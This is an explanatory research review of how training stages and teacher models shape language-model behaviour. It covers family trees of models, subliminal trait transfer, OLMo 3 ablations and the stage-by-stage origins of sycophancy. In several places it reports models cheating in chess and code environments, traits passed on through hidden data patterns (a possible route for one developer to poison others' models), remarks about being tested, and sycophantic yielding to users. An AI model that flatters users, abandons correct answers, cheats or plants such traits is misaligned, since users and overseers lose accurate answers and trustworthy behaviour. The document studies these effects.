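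The same approach would help with AI models. Suppose 20 models trained with reinforcement learning on code all cheat, while none of 20 models without that training do. If each group descends from a single base model, there is only one independent comparison, and any other difference between the two base models could explain the result. But if developers added such training to ten unrelated base models and cheating rose every time, the training would be a much more plausible cause.

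### Rebuilding the family tree from outputs

This kind of analysis needs a family tree of models, and closed developers do not publish one. PhyloLM, a method by Yax and colleagues, estimates the tree from what models write. It treats a prompt as a gene and the start of a model's continuation as the allele, or variant of that gene, that the model carries. The researchers truncated 128 lines from mathematical or programming texts, had each model continue each line 32 times, and kept the first four characters of every continuation.

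Let *P*₁(*a*|*g*) be the share of model 1's continuations of prompt *g* that start with *a*. The similarity between two models is

*S* = Σ *P*₁(*a*|*g*) *P*₂(*a*|*g*) / √(Σ *P*₁(*a*|*g*)² × Σ *P*₂(*a*|*g*)²),

with each sum running over all prompts and starts. Suppose there is one prompt with two possible starts, which model 1 produces 80% and 20% of the time and model 2 produces equally often. Then *S* is 0.5 / √(0.68 × 0.5), or about 0.86. The distance between the models is −log *S*, or about 0.15, a measure that comes from population genetics. An algorithm called neighbour joining then builds the tree by repeatedly joining two models that are close to each other relative to their distance from the rest.

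Yax and colleagues tested the method on five descendants of Mistral 7B whose ancestry is public. It recovered the true tree with the mathematical prompts, but with the programming prompts it got the shape right and misplaced the root. It also grouped most of 111 open and 45 closed models with their families.

The tree has several weaknesses as a record of ancestry. It puts every model at the tip of a branch, although Mistral 7B is the ancestor of other models in the set. Chat services add hidden text to the prompt, so a closed model may not be continuing the same text as an open one. The distances also reflect ability. Yax and colleagues used them to predict the benchmark scores of model families left out of the fitting, with an average correlation of 0.68. So two models may be close because both are good at mathematics, even if they have no common ancestor.

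Borrowing causes a deeper problem, because a tree gives each model only one parent, while a student that starts from one company's base model and trains on the outputs of another company's model, its teacher, has two. Neighbour joining will still produce a tree, but it will place the student near the base, near the teacher or somewhere between, and none of these positions shows both sources.

Suppose the distance between two models is the percentage of prompts they continue differently. Base model B and its sibling C differ on 20% of prompts, and both differ from teacher T on 60%. Student S, built on B, copies B on a random half of the prompts and T on the other half. S is then 30 points from B, 30 from T and 40 from C. There are three ways to split the four models into two pairs, and the distances within the pairs add up to:

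- B–C and S–T: 20 + 30 = 50
- B–S and C–T: 30 + 60 = 90
- B–T and C–S: 60 + 40 = 100

If the distances fitted a tree exactly, the two largest sums would be equal. Here they are 90 and 100, so no tree can reproduce all the distances. With real models, noise would also make the sums unequal, so a researcher would need a larger gap than chance produces. Linguists have not fully solved this problem either. Jäger points out that family trees leave out contact between languages, and that methods combining the two are still at an early stage.

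### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can even pick up a trait from data in which no reader would recognise it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure. A system prompt tells the teacher model to love cats, and the teacher then continues sequences of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. After training on the rest, the student names cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

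Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, report that Cloud and colleagues found this transfer when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model. A simplified calculation shows why the base matters. Let θ be the weights that both models start from and θ + Δ the teacher's weights after it acquires the trait. Let *J* be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into a change in outputs, so that the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is the step size. The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's is

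Δ · (η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η‖*J*Δ‖²,

which is never negative. So imitating the teacher on numbers, or on anything else, tends to move the student in the direction the teacher took, and the trait can come along. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, and the guarantee disappears.

The effect extends beyond favourite animals. Dubiński and colleagues altered a Qwen model's internal activity so that it cheated in a chess environment, then trained unaltered copies on number sequences it generated. The copies tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, while the original model did so in 10.9%. In another experiment, a Qwen teacher that was good at counting letters answered unrelated questions. Training on its answers raised Qwen students' counting accuracy from 27.3% to between 44.1% and 59.8%, depending on the set-up. A student based on Nvidia's Nemotron reached 9.5%, against 9.3% for a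 control. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise reports that animal preferences did not pass between OLMo and Qwen in either direction.

A shared base model is not strictly necessary for a student to pick up its teacher's preference. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small student models on number sequences. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students preferred the target animal more strongly than every control did, and the median gain among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When the two Pythia models differed in their starting weights and data order, only 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo models, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points.

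Students that shared a base model with their teacher had no consistent advantage when they learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from its finished text. A company can train this way if it has both models' weights, but normally not if it only collects answers from a rival's chatbot.

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning fragile. In their experiments, it disappeared when they retrained all of a model's weights instead of adding a small set of new ones, a common shortcut called LoRA. It also faded when they changed the system prompt after training. Wolves appeared in 50.4% of one student model's answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt, close to the 8.9% measured before training. Tang and colleagues, however, observed transfer after retraining all the weights, though in a very small model.

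These results suggest that hidden patterns in a rival's text will usually have little effect on models built by laboratories that pretrain their own base models. The risk is greater among developers who start from the same open weights, because one could publish harmless-looking data that changes the behaviour of the others' models.

Traits can also pass between models through visible content. This does not require a shared base. Any student that imitates a teacher's flattering answers can learn to flatter users. DeepSeek-R1's remarks about being tested, which ended up in OLMo's training data, are another example of visible content. By contrast, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes the hidden route as a student matching the teacher's internal activity, with no role for the meaning of the text.

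Visible content that carries a trait can be hard to spot. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) cites an experiment by Draganov and colleagues in which a set of concise answers passed biases between model families, and none of the defences they tried could reliably detect those biases in the data. A developer could estimate how much visible content and the hidden route each contribute by training two students on the same teacher's answers, one that shares the teacher's base and one that doesn't, before and after removing every passage that shows the trait. If removing the passages reduces the trait only in the student with a different base, the other student is probably still learning it through the hidden route.

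## What can be tested when a whole training pipeline is public?

A researcher needs the base weights, the data and the training code to train student models on the same answers before and after removing a trait. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, releases most of these for Tülu 3 and all of them for OLMo 3. With these pipelines, researchers can change one part of the training recipe, train again and measure the resulting model. Comparisons of finished products always lack this model, which differs from the original in only one part of its recipe.

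### Tülu 3 and OLMo 3

Tülu 3, from 2024, covers only post-training. Ai2 took Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, applied SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order, and released the data, the code and the checkpoints. For the DPO pairs, a pool of models answered each prompt and GPT-4o judged the answers. Researchers can use Tülu 3 to compare ways of post-training Llama. But Meta has not published Llama 3.1's pretraining text, so they can't check whether a habit came from that text or see what happens without it.

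The OLMo models remove this obstacle. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how Ai2 applied Tülu 3's methods to a base model of its own, whose full training data and thousands of intermediate checkpoints are public. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe the next generation, which has versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. OLMo 3 Think reasons in writing before it answers, and OLMo 3 Instruct answers directly. Other companies' models wrote or judged much of the data (a token is a word or part of a word):

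| Stage | Amount | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | up to 5.9 trillion tokens | Web pages, academic papers, code |
| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens | Selected web text, Tülu 3's example answers, text by GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Qwen3 and others |
| Long-document training | 50 or 100 billion tokens | Scientific papers, mid-training data |
| Think: SFT | 2.3 million examples | Answers mostly by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 |
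| Think: DPO | 200,000 pairs | Preferred answers by Qwen3 32B, rejected ones by Qwen3 0.6B |
| Think: reinforcement learning | 105,000 prompts | Automatic checks, with Qwen3 32B judging chat answers |
| Instruct: SFT | 2.2 million examples | Answers by GPT-4.1 and other models |
| Instruct: DPO | 260,000 pairs | The same two Qwen3 models, plus pairs judged by GPT-4.1 |
| Instruct: reinforcement learning | 172,000 prompts | As for Think, with easier problems |

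OLMo 3 therefore has teachers from Alibaba (QwQ and Qwen3), DeepSeek and OpenAI, and may have inherited behaviors from any of them. Some of its methods also resemble those of other developers. According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a post by one of the model's developers, the team settled on a DPO method for reasoning very similar to the one Hugging Face used for SmolLM3 with Qwen3. In an open project, outsiders can at least see such a connection and test its effects.

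The model card on Hugging Face lists separate checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR, so anyone can download a model from the middle of post-training. But repeating the whole process is expensive. Ettinger and colleagues report that training the first 32-billion-parameter Think model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, which would cost roughly $2.75 million to rent. About 47 of those days went into the base model. Most outside experiments therefore start from a finished base model and vary only what comes after it.

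### Instruct begins where Think's fine-tuning ends

Ai2 started Instruct from the checkpoint that Think had reached after SFT, so the two models are not separate forks of one base model. In a test on an intermediate 7-billion-parameter model, starting there raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8. Instruct's answers contain no leftover reasoning text, but other habits could survive. For example, Think learned from data that included DeepSeek-R1's remarks about being tested, so Instruct's weights were trained on those remarks too. If both finished models share a habit, it may count as only one observation of the effect of Think's SFT.

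Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied a byproduct for which this matters. Post-trained models tend to give less varied answers than their base models. The researchers had 13 OLMo 3 models answer each prompt 16 times, on 15 tasks, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

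| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Instruct's SFT stage restored 24 points of diversity, since the model had lost 62% before the stage and 38% after it. Reading the two rows as independent forks would give the effect the wrong sign, making the stage seem to remove 38%. Karouzos and colleagues point out this recovery and caution that it partly reflects what happens when a model with little diversity is trained further. Training the base model directly on Instruct's data would isolate the effect of the data.

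Both routes use SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in the same order, yet the largest losses occur at different stages. So the algorithm alone does not predict where diversity will fall. Karouzos and colleagues suspect the data, because Think's fine-tuning answers came from only two teachers. They ruled out one alternative, that writing out the reasoning narrows the final answers, because diversity did not recover when they made the Think models skip their reasoning. Skipping it also lowered accuracy by 18% on one set of maths problems.

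### Seven ways to compare

Public pipelines allow several kinds of comparison, each with different things held fixed:

| Comparison | Example | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive checkpoints | Think after SFT and after DPO | One whole stage | Everything before that stage |
| Forks from one base | Meta's and Ai2's versions of Llama 3.1 | All of post-training | The base model |
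| A longer stage | OLMo 3 and OLMo 3.1 Think | Number of training steps | Data, algorithm and starting point |
| A skipped stage | OLMo 3 RL-Zero | No SFT or DPO | The base model |
| Removal of one dataset | Mid-training without instructions or reasoning | Part of the data | Algorithm and total amount of data |
| Repeated seeds | Two mid-training runs of the 32-billion-parameter model | Chance elements | The rest of the recipe |
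| Swapped fine-tuning data | OLMo and T5, each tuned on both models' data | Base and data, separately | The fine-tuning method |

OLMo 3.1 Think is the cleanest example of a single change. Ai2 extended the 32-billion-parameter model's reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps, which raised its score on one instruction-following test from 47.6 to 68.1. The extra steps reused the same prompts, so the comparison can't separate the effect of longer training from that of more repetition. It also can't measure the effect of the first 750 steps.

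RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. It kept 93% of the base model's diversity in Karouzos and colleagues' tests, so reinforcement learning, at least in this form, does not by itself narrow a model's answers much. But the base model had already been trained on instructions and worked reasoning from two teacher models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, during mid-training. RL-Zero's prompts and answer format also differ from those of the Think route, so the gap between RL-Zero and Think does not come only from skipping two stages.

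When researchers remove a dataset, they have to decide what replaces it. Ettinger and colleagues removed the instructions and reasoning from an intermediate mid-training mix and replaced them with more of the remaining data. The average maths score was 43.1 without them and 48.7 with them. In early SFT tests, they instead added up to 100,000 examples of one kind to a basic mix of 100,000, so these models also trained longer. Examples of following precise instructions raised a score for that skill from 35.7 to 70.4. Other additions raised it only to between 39.6 and 53.4, so longer training probably explains little of the jump.

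Removing data can also test whether a leaked benchmark inflated a model's score. Ai2 found that one data source contained all of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and compared mid-training runs with and without those problems. The model trained without them did better on GSM8K. The developers of Marin, another open model, saw the same result and attributed it to the leaked problems having a different format from the test. So finding a benchmark in the training data does not prove that it inflated the score.

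In any of these comparisons, a difference due to chance can look like a real effect. Two mid-training runs of the 32-billion-parameter model that differed only in their random seed ended about 1.4 points apart on maths. A difference of that size between two recipes would be weak evidence of a real effect if each had been tried only once. Testing one finished model repeatedly does not solve this problem, because it measures only the variation in that model's answers.

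### Why a stage is not an algorithm

The Think models after SFT and after DPO differ in more than the training algorithm. For DPO, Ai2 also took answers from Qwen3 instead of QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, used a different mix of prompts, and made one pass over 200,000 pairs instead of two passes over 2.3 million examples. If the model flattered users more after this stage, the switch to Qwen3 could be the cause.

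A third model helps separate these influences. Let *M*₀ be the model after SFT, *M*_DPO the same model after DPO, and *M*_im a copy of *M*₀ that learns to imitate the preferred answers and never sees the rejected ones. For any outcome *y*,

*y*(*M*_DPO) − *y*(*M*₀) = [*y*(*M*_DPO) − *y*(*M*_im)] + [*y*(*M*_im) − *y*(*M*₀)].

The first bracket is what DPO adds or removes when the preferred answers stay the same, and the second is the effect of further training to imitate the new answers. Ettinger and colleagues trained all three models at the 7-billion-parameter size and compared their average scores on ten ability benchmarks. *M*₀ scored 70.3, *M*_im 64.5 and *M*_DPO 72.9, so the gain of 2.6 points from *M*₀ to *M*_DPO is the sum of +8.4 for the first bracket and −5.8 for the second. Imitating Qwen3's answers lowered the average score, even though learning to prefer those answers over worse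 ones raised it. Researchers could score the same three models for flattery or cheating.

Even the 8.4 points are not the effect of the algorithm alone, because DPO uses rejected answers that the imitating model never saw. For a prompt *x* with preferred answer *c* and rejected answer *r*, standard DPO minimises

−log σ(β [log(π(*c*|*x*)/π₀(*c*|*x*)) − log(π(*r*|*x*)/π₀(*r*|*x*))]).

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is that probability before DPO, β sets how strongly the model responds to the pairs, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training widens the gap in probability between the two answers, so it can strengthen anything that tends to distinguish them, including traits no one intended to train.

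Answer length is an example. Qwen3 32B writes longer answers than Qwen3 0.6B, so a model trained on pairs of their answers learns to be wordy as well as capable. For Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues kept only chat pairs whose answers differed by at most 100 tokens, which made the model's answers much shorter. Its scores on some maths tests fell at first, but after reinforcement learning the model with shorter answers performed better overall. Wordiness therefore looks like a byproduct that depends on the recipe, because a simple change in the data reduced it without making the final model less capable.

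The choice of pairs can also change how much DPO seems to help. Starting from an Instruct model that averaged 51.9 on nine benchmarks, Ettinger and colleagues ran DPO with several sets of pairs. The results ranged from 55.4 to 60.4, a gain of anywhere between 3.5 and 8.5 points. To isolate the algorithm, a researcher would need to compare DPO with another method that uses both answers, such as reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on the same pairs. With *D* for the pairs and *k* for the amount of training, the contrast is

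E[*y*(DPO, *D*, *M*₀, *k*)] − E[*y*(other method, *D*, *M*₀, *k*)],

averaged over several random seeds. Repeating it with different pairs would show whether the answer depends on *D*.

The order of stages matters as well. Ettinger and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model with and without DPO first. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, reinforcement learning lowered the score from 84.1 to 83.2 when it followed SFT directly, but raised it from 83.7 to 86.8 when it followed DPO. These are single runs, and the training problems also differed because the researchers used each starting model to filter out problems that were too easy for it. Still, the same stage may help one model and harm another, and comparing checkpoints from a single sequence of stages can't reveal this.

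### Four versions of Llama in conversation

Forks allow a more direct comparison between post-training and everything else that separates companies' models. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses four models built on Llama 3.1 8B: Meta's own Instruct model, Tülu 3 after DPO, Tülu 3 after RLVR, and a version that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. "Recipe" in this paper means only post-training, which is narrower than König and colleagues' use of the word.

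One model replied to a post from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, and a second model then replied to the first. All 16 ordered pairings, including each model with itself, did this for 100,000 posts. The researchers counted a reply as hedging if its last paragraph contained any of 18 phrases, such as "perhaps" or "I think". The table shows how often the second model hedged:

| First reply from | Meta Instruct | Tülu 3 DPO | Tülu 3 RLVR | R1-trained |
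|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Instruct | 40% | 28% | 29% | 20% |
| Tülu 3 DPO | 34% | 21% | 21% | 16% |
| Tülu 3 RLVR | 35% | 24% | 23% | 16% |
| R1-trained | 40% | 20% | 22% | 34% |

The R1-trained model hedged in 16% of its replies to a Tülu model and in 34% of its replies to a copy of itself. This 18-point gap is larger than any hedging gap in a comparison group of ordinary chat models from Alibaba, Meta, Google and DeepSeek. The researchers conclude that post-training predicts conversational behaviour better than model family does.

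But the 18 points measure the effect of the partner, because the responding model has the same weights in both cases and only the text it replies to changes. Each row shows the effect of post-training on the responder, since all four models in it answer the same partner. Rates within each row differ by 18 to 20 points, so post-training does affect hedging considerably. Most of that spread comes from Meta's model and the R1-trained one. The two Tülu models are successive checkpoints and never differ by more than about 2 points, so the four recipes are closer to three.

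The phrase counter is also less reliable for the Llama versions, where the measurement matters most. Its agreement (Cohen's kappa) with another language model that judged the same replies was only 0.38 for these versions, compared with 0.70 for the four companies' chat models. If the counter flags a share *p* of replies that hedge and a share *f* of replies that don't, the measured gap is (*p* − *f*) times the real one. If *p* and *f* are the same with every partner, the real gap is larger than 18 points. But if the R1-trained model writes "I think" more often to a copy of itself without softening any claim, *f* changes with the partner and part of the measured gap is false. Removing the ten phrases most typical of particular families did not change the overall result, which makes a false gap less likely but doesn't rule it out.

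Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that "recipe" combines the algorithm, the data, the developer's selection of examples and the format of the answers. DeepSeek's version of Llama differs from Meta's in all of these. Each company also post-trained its own model, so a gap between Qwen and Gemma reflects both post-training and the base model. Comparing the two influences fairly would require giving all four base models the same post-training.

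The comparison group also contains no model trained on reasoning, which may determine the result. The researchers measured how much three models differed in how often they hedged, challenged and corrected, where 0 means no difference. Three versions of Llama, including the R1-trained one, scored 0.251, while one model each from Meta, Alibaba and Google scored 0.034. When Tülu 3 RLVR replaced the R1-trained model, the score for the three Llama versions fell to 0.005. These scores are rough because the phrase lists for challenges and corrections barely agreed with the judge. In a version of Qwen trained on R1's outputs, hedging hardly depended on the partner, though the phrase counter was even less reliable for that model.

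For first replies, where no partner is involved, the Llama versions differed by up to 19.5 points when the researchers counted only the last paragraph. The four companies' chat models differed by up to 23.4 points. The safest reading is that different post-training of one base model can change hedging by about as much as companies' ordinary chat models differ from one another. Whether it changes hedging more depends on the choice of models and measure.

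### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, varied the base model and the fine-tuning data separately. They fine-tuned two base models, Ai2's first OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, on each of two collections of example answers, Tulu-2 and Flan. They used three random seeds for each combination, which gave 12 models.

The researchers tested these models for 32 cognitive biases, meaning systematic departures from rational judgement. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked how much to allocate to some purpose, with or without first mentioning 74%. The bias score, between −1 and 1, is the normalised difference between the two answers. Models fine-tuned on the same collection should have similar scores, whatever their base model, if biases come from the fine-tuning data, while models built on OLMo should have similar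 scores, whatever data they were tuned on, if biases come from the base model.

Models that shared a base had more similar biases than models that shared fine-tuning data. With each model's 32 scores treated as a point in space, the average distance between two models was 1.18 if they shared a base and 1.33 if they did not. The average was 1.24 if they shared fine-tuning data and 1.28 if they did not. An algorithm that sorted the models into two groups, without using information about their origins, put almost all of them with others of the same base. Still, a different base increased the distance by only about 12%, so even models with the same base differed a great deal.

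The base model mattered even for biases it barely showed before fine-tuning. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable, both base models scored close to zero. After each was fine-tuned on its original data, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the data, most models kept the sign typical of their base model. Pretraining apparently affected how the models responded to fine-tuning, so testing only the base models would have missed this effect.

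A single training run can be misleading, since some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Itzhak and colleagues compared the averages over three seeds with the scores of the original developers' models, which had the same base model and fine-tuning data. The correlations were 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, so the averages explain only about a quarter to a third of the variation in the original models' scores.

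Two bases are too few to show which part of pretraining matters. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and data, and any of these could be the cause. The fine-tuning was also lighter than usual, which would make the base's influence look larger. The researchers used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. They found the same pattern in fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that others had trained on Tulu-2 or ShareGPT. That answers the objection about light fine-tuning, but both datasets consist largely of chatbot conversations, so the choice between them had less chance to make a difference.

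The findings of Itzhak and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues can both be right. Itzhak and colleagues compared two very different base models and changed only the SFT examples. Zhang and colleagues kept one base model and included a model trained on long written reasoning, which is a much bigger change than replacing one set of chat answers with another. The two studies also looked at different behaviours, and a habit of phrasing such as hedging may be easier to change in post-training than a bias in judgement.

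A stronger test would apply two very different kinds of post-training to each of two modern base models. Ai2 has already done close to half of this. Tülu 3 post-trains Llama 3.1, and OLMo 2 applies a similar recipe, with some of the data changed, to Ai2's own base. The other half would require training both bases on the same set of R1's answers, with several seeds each.

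## Which stage of training makes models sycophantic?

Researchers have traced sycophancy through open pipelines more closely than any other training byproduct. The usual explanation is that preference training (DPO and similar methods) causes it, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

The main evidence that preference training makes models sycophantic comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023). They found sycophancy in several assistants already in use. They also found that people often prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, as do preference models, which learn to predict people's choices. These findings show that preference training can reward sycophancy, but they don't rule out that the models were already sycophantic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) points out that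 later papers also attributed sycophancy to preference training without testing the earlier stages.

### Scores after each stage

Yang and colleagues ran three sycophancy tests on the released checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B Instruct, Tülu 3 8B and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 3B. In SycEval, the model answers a maths or medical question, and the tester then argues for a different answer, sometimes with an invented citation. The score is the share of correct answers that the model changes to wrong ones. In a test by Perez and colleagues, users describe their views and ask a question with two possible answers. The score is how often the model sides with the user, so 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT gives the model requests for personal advice and measures how often it comforts the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

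| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
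| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine rows, the SFT checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in only four rows, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that pretraining and SFT produce most of the sycophancy, and that preference training contributes less, and inconsistently.

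The table supports a weaker conclusion. Three of the four increases belong to OLMo 3, whose score rose on every test, so preference training had a small but consistent effect on that model. The 92% figure also compares total scores, and much of each total was already present in the base model. On the opinion test, OLMo 3's base model scored 77% as high as the final model. Later training added 21.9 points, of which 8.0 came from SFT, 2.2 from DPO and 11.7 from RLVR.

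So more than half of that gain came from reinforcement learning rather than SFT or preference training. The rise was largest on political questions, where agreement went from 75.2% to 93.0%. OLMo 3's reinforcement learning uses Qwen3 32B to judge chat answers, and a judge that scores agreeable answers higher could have much the same effect as preference pairs. Retraining without the judged chat prompts would test this. In Tülu 3, RLVR added only 1.5 points.

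### What the averages hide

Several scores were so high after SFT that later stages could hardly raise them. DPO raised Tülu 3's score only from 84.8% to 92.0%, but that nearly halved the share of answers that went against the user, from 15.2% to 8.0%.

Averaging also hides changes in opposite directions. When users described a conflict in which an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, DPO made OLMo 3 comfort them more often (from 74.0% to 87.6% of answers) and avoid direct guidance more often (from 65.8% to 83.9%), but accept their version of events less often (from 87.7% to 70.5%). The ELEPHANT average in the table includes only the first of these three measures, so it leaves out the two largest changes DPO made.

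A training stage can reduce one kind of sycophancy and increase another. In SycEval, SFT lowered Tülu 3's overall sycophancy rate from 59.0% to 50.9%, but the rate fell on maths questions (from 54.6% to 27.6%) and rose on medical questions (from 61.2% to 79.6%). A SmolLM3 checkpoint taken after mid-training gave up correct answers less often than any other checkpoint in the study (24.5%), but sided with users' opinions more often than any other (96.1%).

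The base models' scores are the least reliable. Base models aren't trained to chat, so Yang and colleagues gave them a plain question-and-answer format. Even so, only 15–48% of their ELEPHANT answers were coherent and relevant, and the table counts only those. If all of OLMo 3's base answers counted, its score would be about 37% instead of 52.9%, and the apparent effect of SFT, some of which is the model learning to answer, would grow from 31 points to 47.

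The study also can't rule out human preferences as a cause of sycophancy, because these pipelines hardly test their effect. Language models judged or generated most of the preference pairs for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, and SmolLM3 reused part of Tülu 3's collection. Preference training could also be the original source of a rise during SFT, because much of the SFT data came from commercial models that had already gone through preference training. If GPT-4.1 learned to flatter from human ratings and OLMo 3 then imitated its answers, the flattery would appear at OLMo 3's SFT stage. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace such influences, since the commercial recipes are secret.

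### Looking for sycophancy in the training data

Yang and colleagues used models' internal activity to find out which training data makes them sycophantic. For each of 450 questions from the opinion test, they computed the difference between a model's internal activity on the sycophantic answer and its activity on the other answer. They averaged these differences to get a direction in the space of internal activity, then measured how far each training example moves the model along that direction.

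SFT examples and preference examples scored about equally on average, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each pipeline were SFT datasets. SFT also used 7 times as many examples as preference training for Tülu 3, 17 times as many for OLMo 3 and 43 times as many for SmolLM3. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that models are exposed to most sycophantic material during SFT, but they call the measure suggestive, not proof of cause.

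The highest-scoring datasets make even that reading doubtful. For OLMo 3, the top dataset consists of school maths problems about invented people, such as a farmer who wants to check a news report by weighing his cows, and the solutions contain no flattery. The direction may respond more to named characters and cheerful words than to sycophancy. The direction is also weakest for OLMo 3, the model whose scores rose most consistently. Adding it to the model's activity raised sycophancy on 20 open-ended prompts by 0.8 points out of 100, well within the margin of error, compared with 26.5 points for SmolLM3 and 20.2 for Tülu 3, although subtracting it lowered OLMo 3's sycophancy by 11 points. For Tülu 3, repeating the analysis with the base model produced a dataset ranking almost unrelated to the first, with a correlation of 0.18.

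DPO trains on the difference between the two answers in a pair, so the average score of preference data is also the wrong quantity to use for it. In all three pipelines, the preferred answers scored higher on the sycophancy direction than the rejected ones. For Tülu 3 the difference was 0.021, more than the SFT data's average of 0.014. The number of examples doesn't measure how strongly the model learned from that difference.

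### Yielding before post-training

SycEval has no control for models that change their answers for no reason. Huang and Cai (2026) included one in a much larger study, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from the middle of pretraining. The checkpoints came from 30 lineages, where a lineage is the series of checkpoints that leads to one released model.

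Huang and Cai use 240 short accounts in which someone describes what they did. The user asks whether the action was wrong or acceptable. The researchers write the model's first verdict themselves, so that every checkpoint starts from the same answer, and they run each account once with each verdict. The user then gives the opposite opinion, challenges the answer without naming another, or makes the neutral remark "I have been looking at this particular question again this evening". The model gives a second verdict, and the researchers read off the probability that it differs from the first.

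The amount of yielding to an opposing opinion is

*S* = ½ Σ [flip(*r*, opposing opinion) − flip(*r*, neutral remark)],

where *r* is the planted verdict and the sum covers both verdicts. Near the end of ordinary pretraining, OLMo 3 7B changed its verdict with probability 0.46 after the neutral remark alone. Without the control, all of those changes would have counted as sycophancy.

*S* rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of OLMo 3 7B's mid-training, when Ai2 introduced data containing instructions. Based on the published rates, about three-fifths of the increase came from the model changing its answer more often under opposition (0.70 to 0.91), and the rest came from it changing its answer less often after the neutral remark (0.46 to 0.32).

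When the user's opinion appeared in the same message as the question, mid-training barely changed its influence on the model's verdict. The jump in deference in other formats may therefore reflect what the model learned about conversations, where the last speaker often corrects the one before. Huang and Cai can tell when the change happened but not what caused it, because several things change at once when mid-training starts. Testing a model whose mid-training mix contained no instructions would help, and Ettinger and colleagues have already trained such models to study their maths ability.

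In other lineages, sycophancy emerged at different stages. *S* stayed low throughout pretraining for Apertus v1 8B, a Swiss open model, although its data included instruction-style text. SFT then raised *S* from 0.10 to 0.27, and the final model reached 0.30. K2-Horizon 3.7B was sycophantic from its earliest public checkpoint. Across 29 lineages, *S* changed by a median of 0.11 between the base and final models, rising in some and falling in others. Post-training lowered *S* for OLMo 3 Instruct but raised it for OLMo 3 Think.

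In most lineages, models yield to a stated opinion before any preference training. They may not yield as early to a bare challenge such as "Are you sure?". In OLMo 3, yielding to bare challenges appeared about 2,000 mid-training steps later than yielding to stated opinions, and was weaker at first. Huang and Cai also cite an anonymous 2026 study, *Locating sycophancy across training stages in open language models*, which found that base models rarely gave up their own correct answers under a bare challenge, while post-trained models did.

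### When DPO passes on a teacher's sycophancy

Preference training also has its clearest effect on how models respond to bare challenges. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 7B a set of 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in their study first answered correctly. They then challenged its answers in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to the claim that research proves the answer wrong. The SFT checkpoint switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time and the DPO checkpoint 32%. RLVR left the rate about the same.

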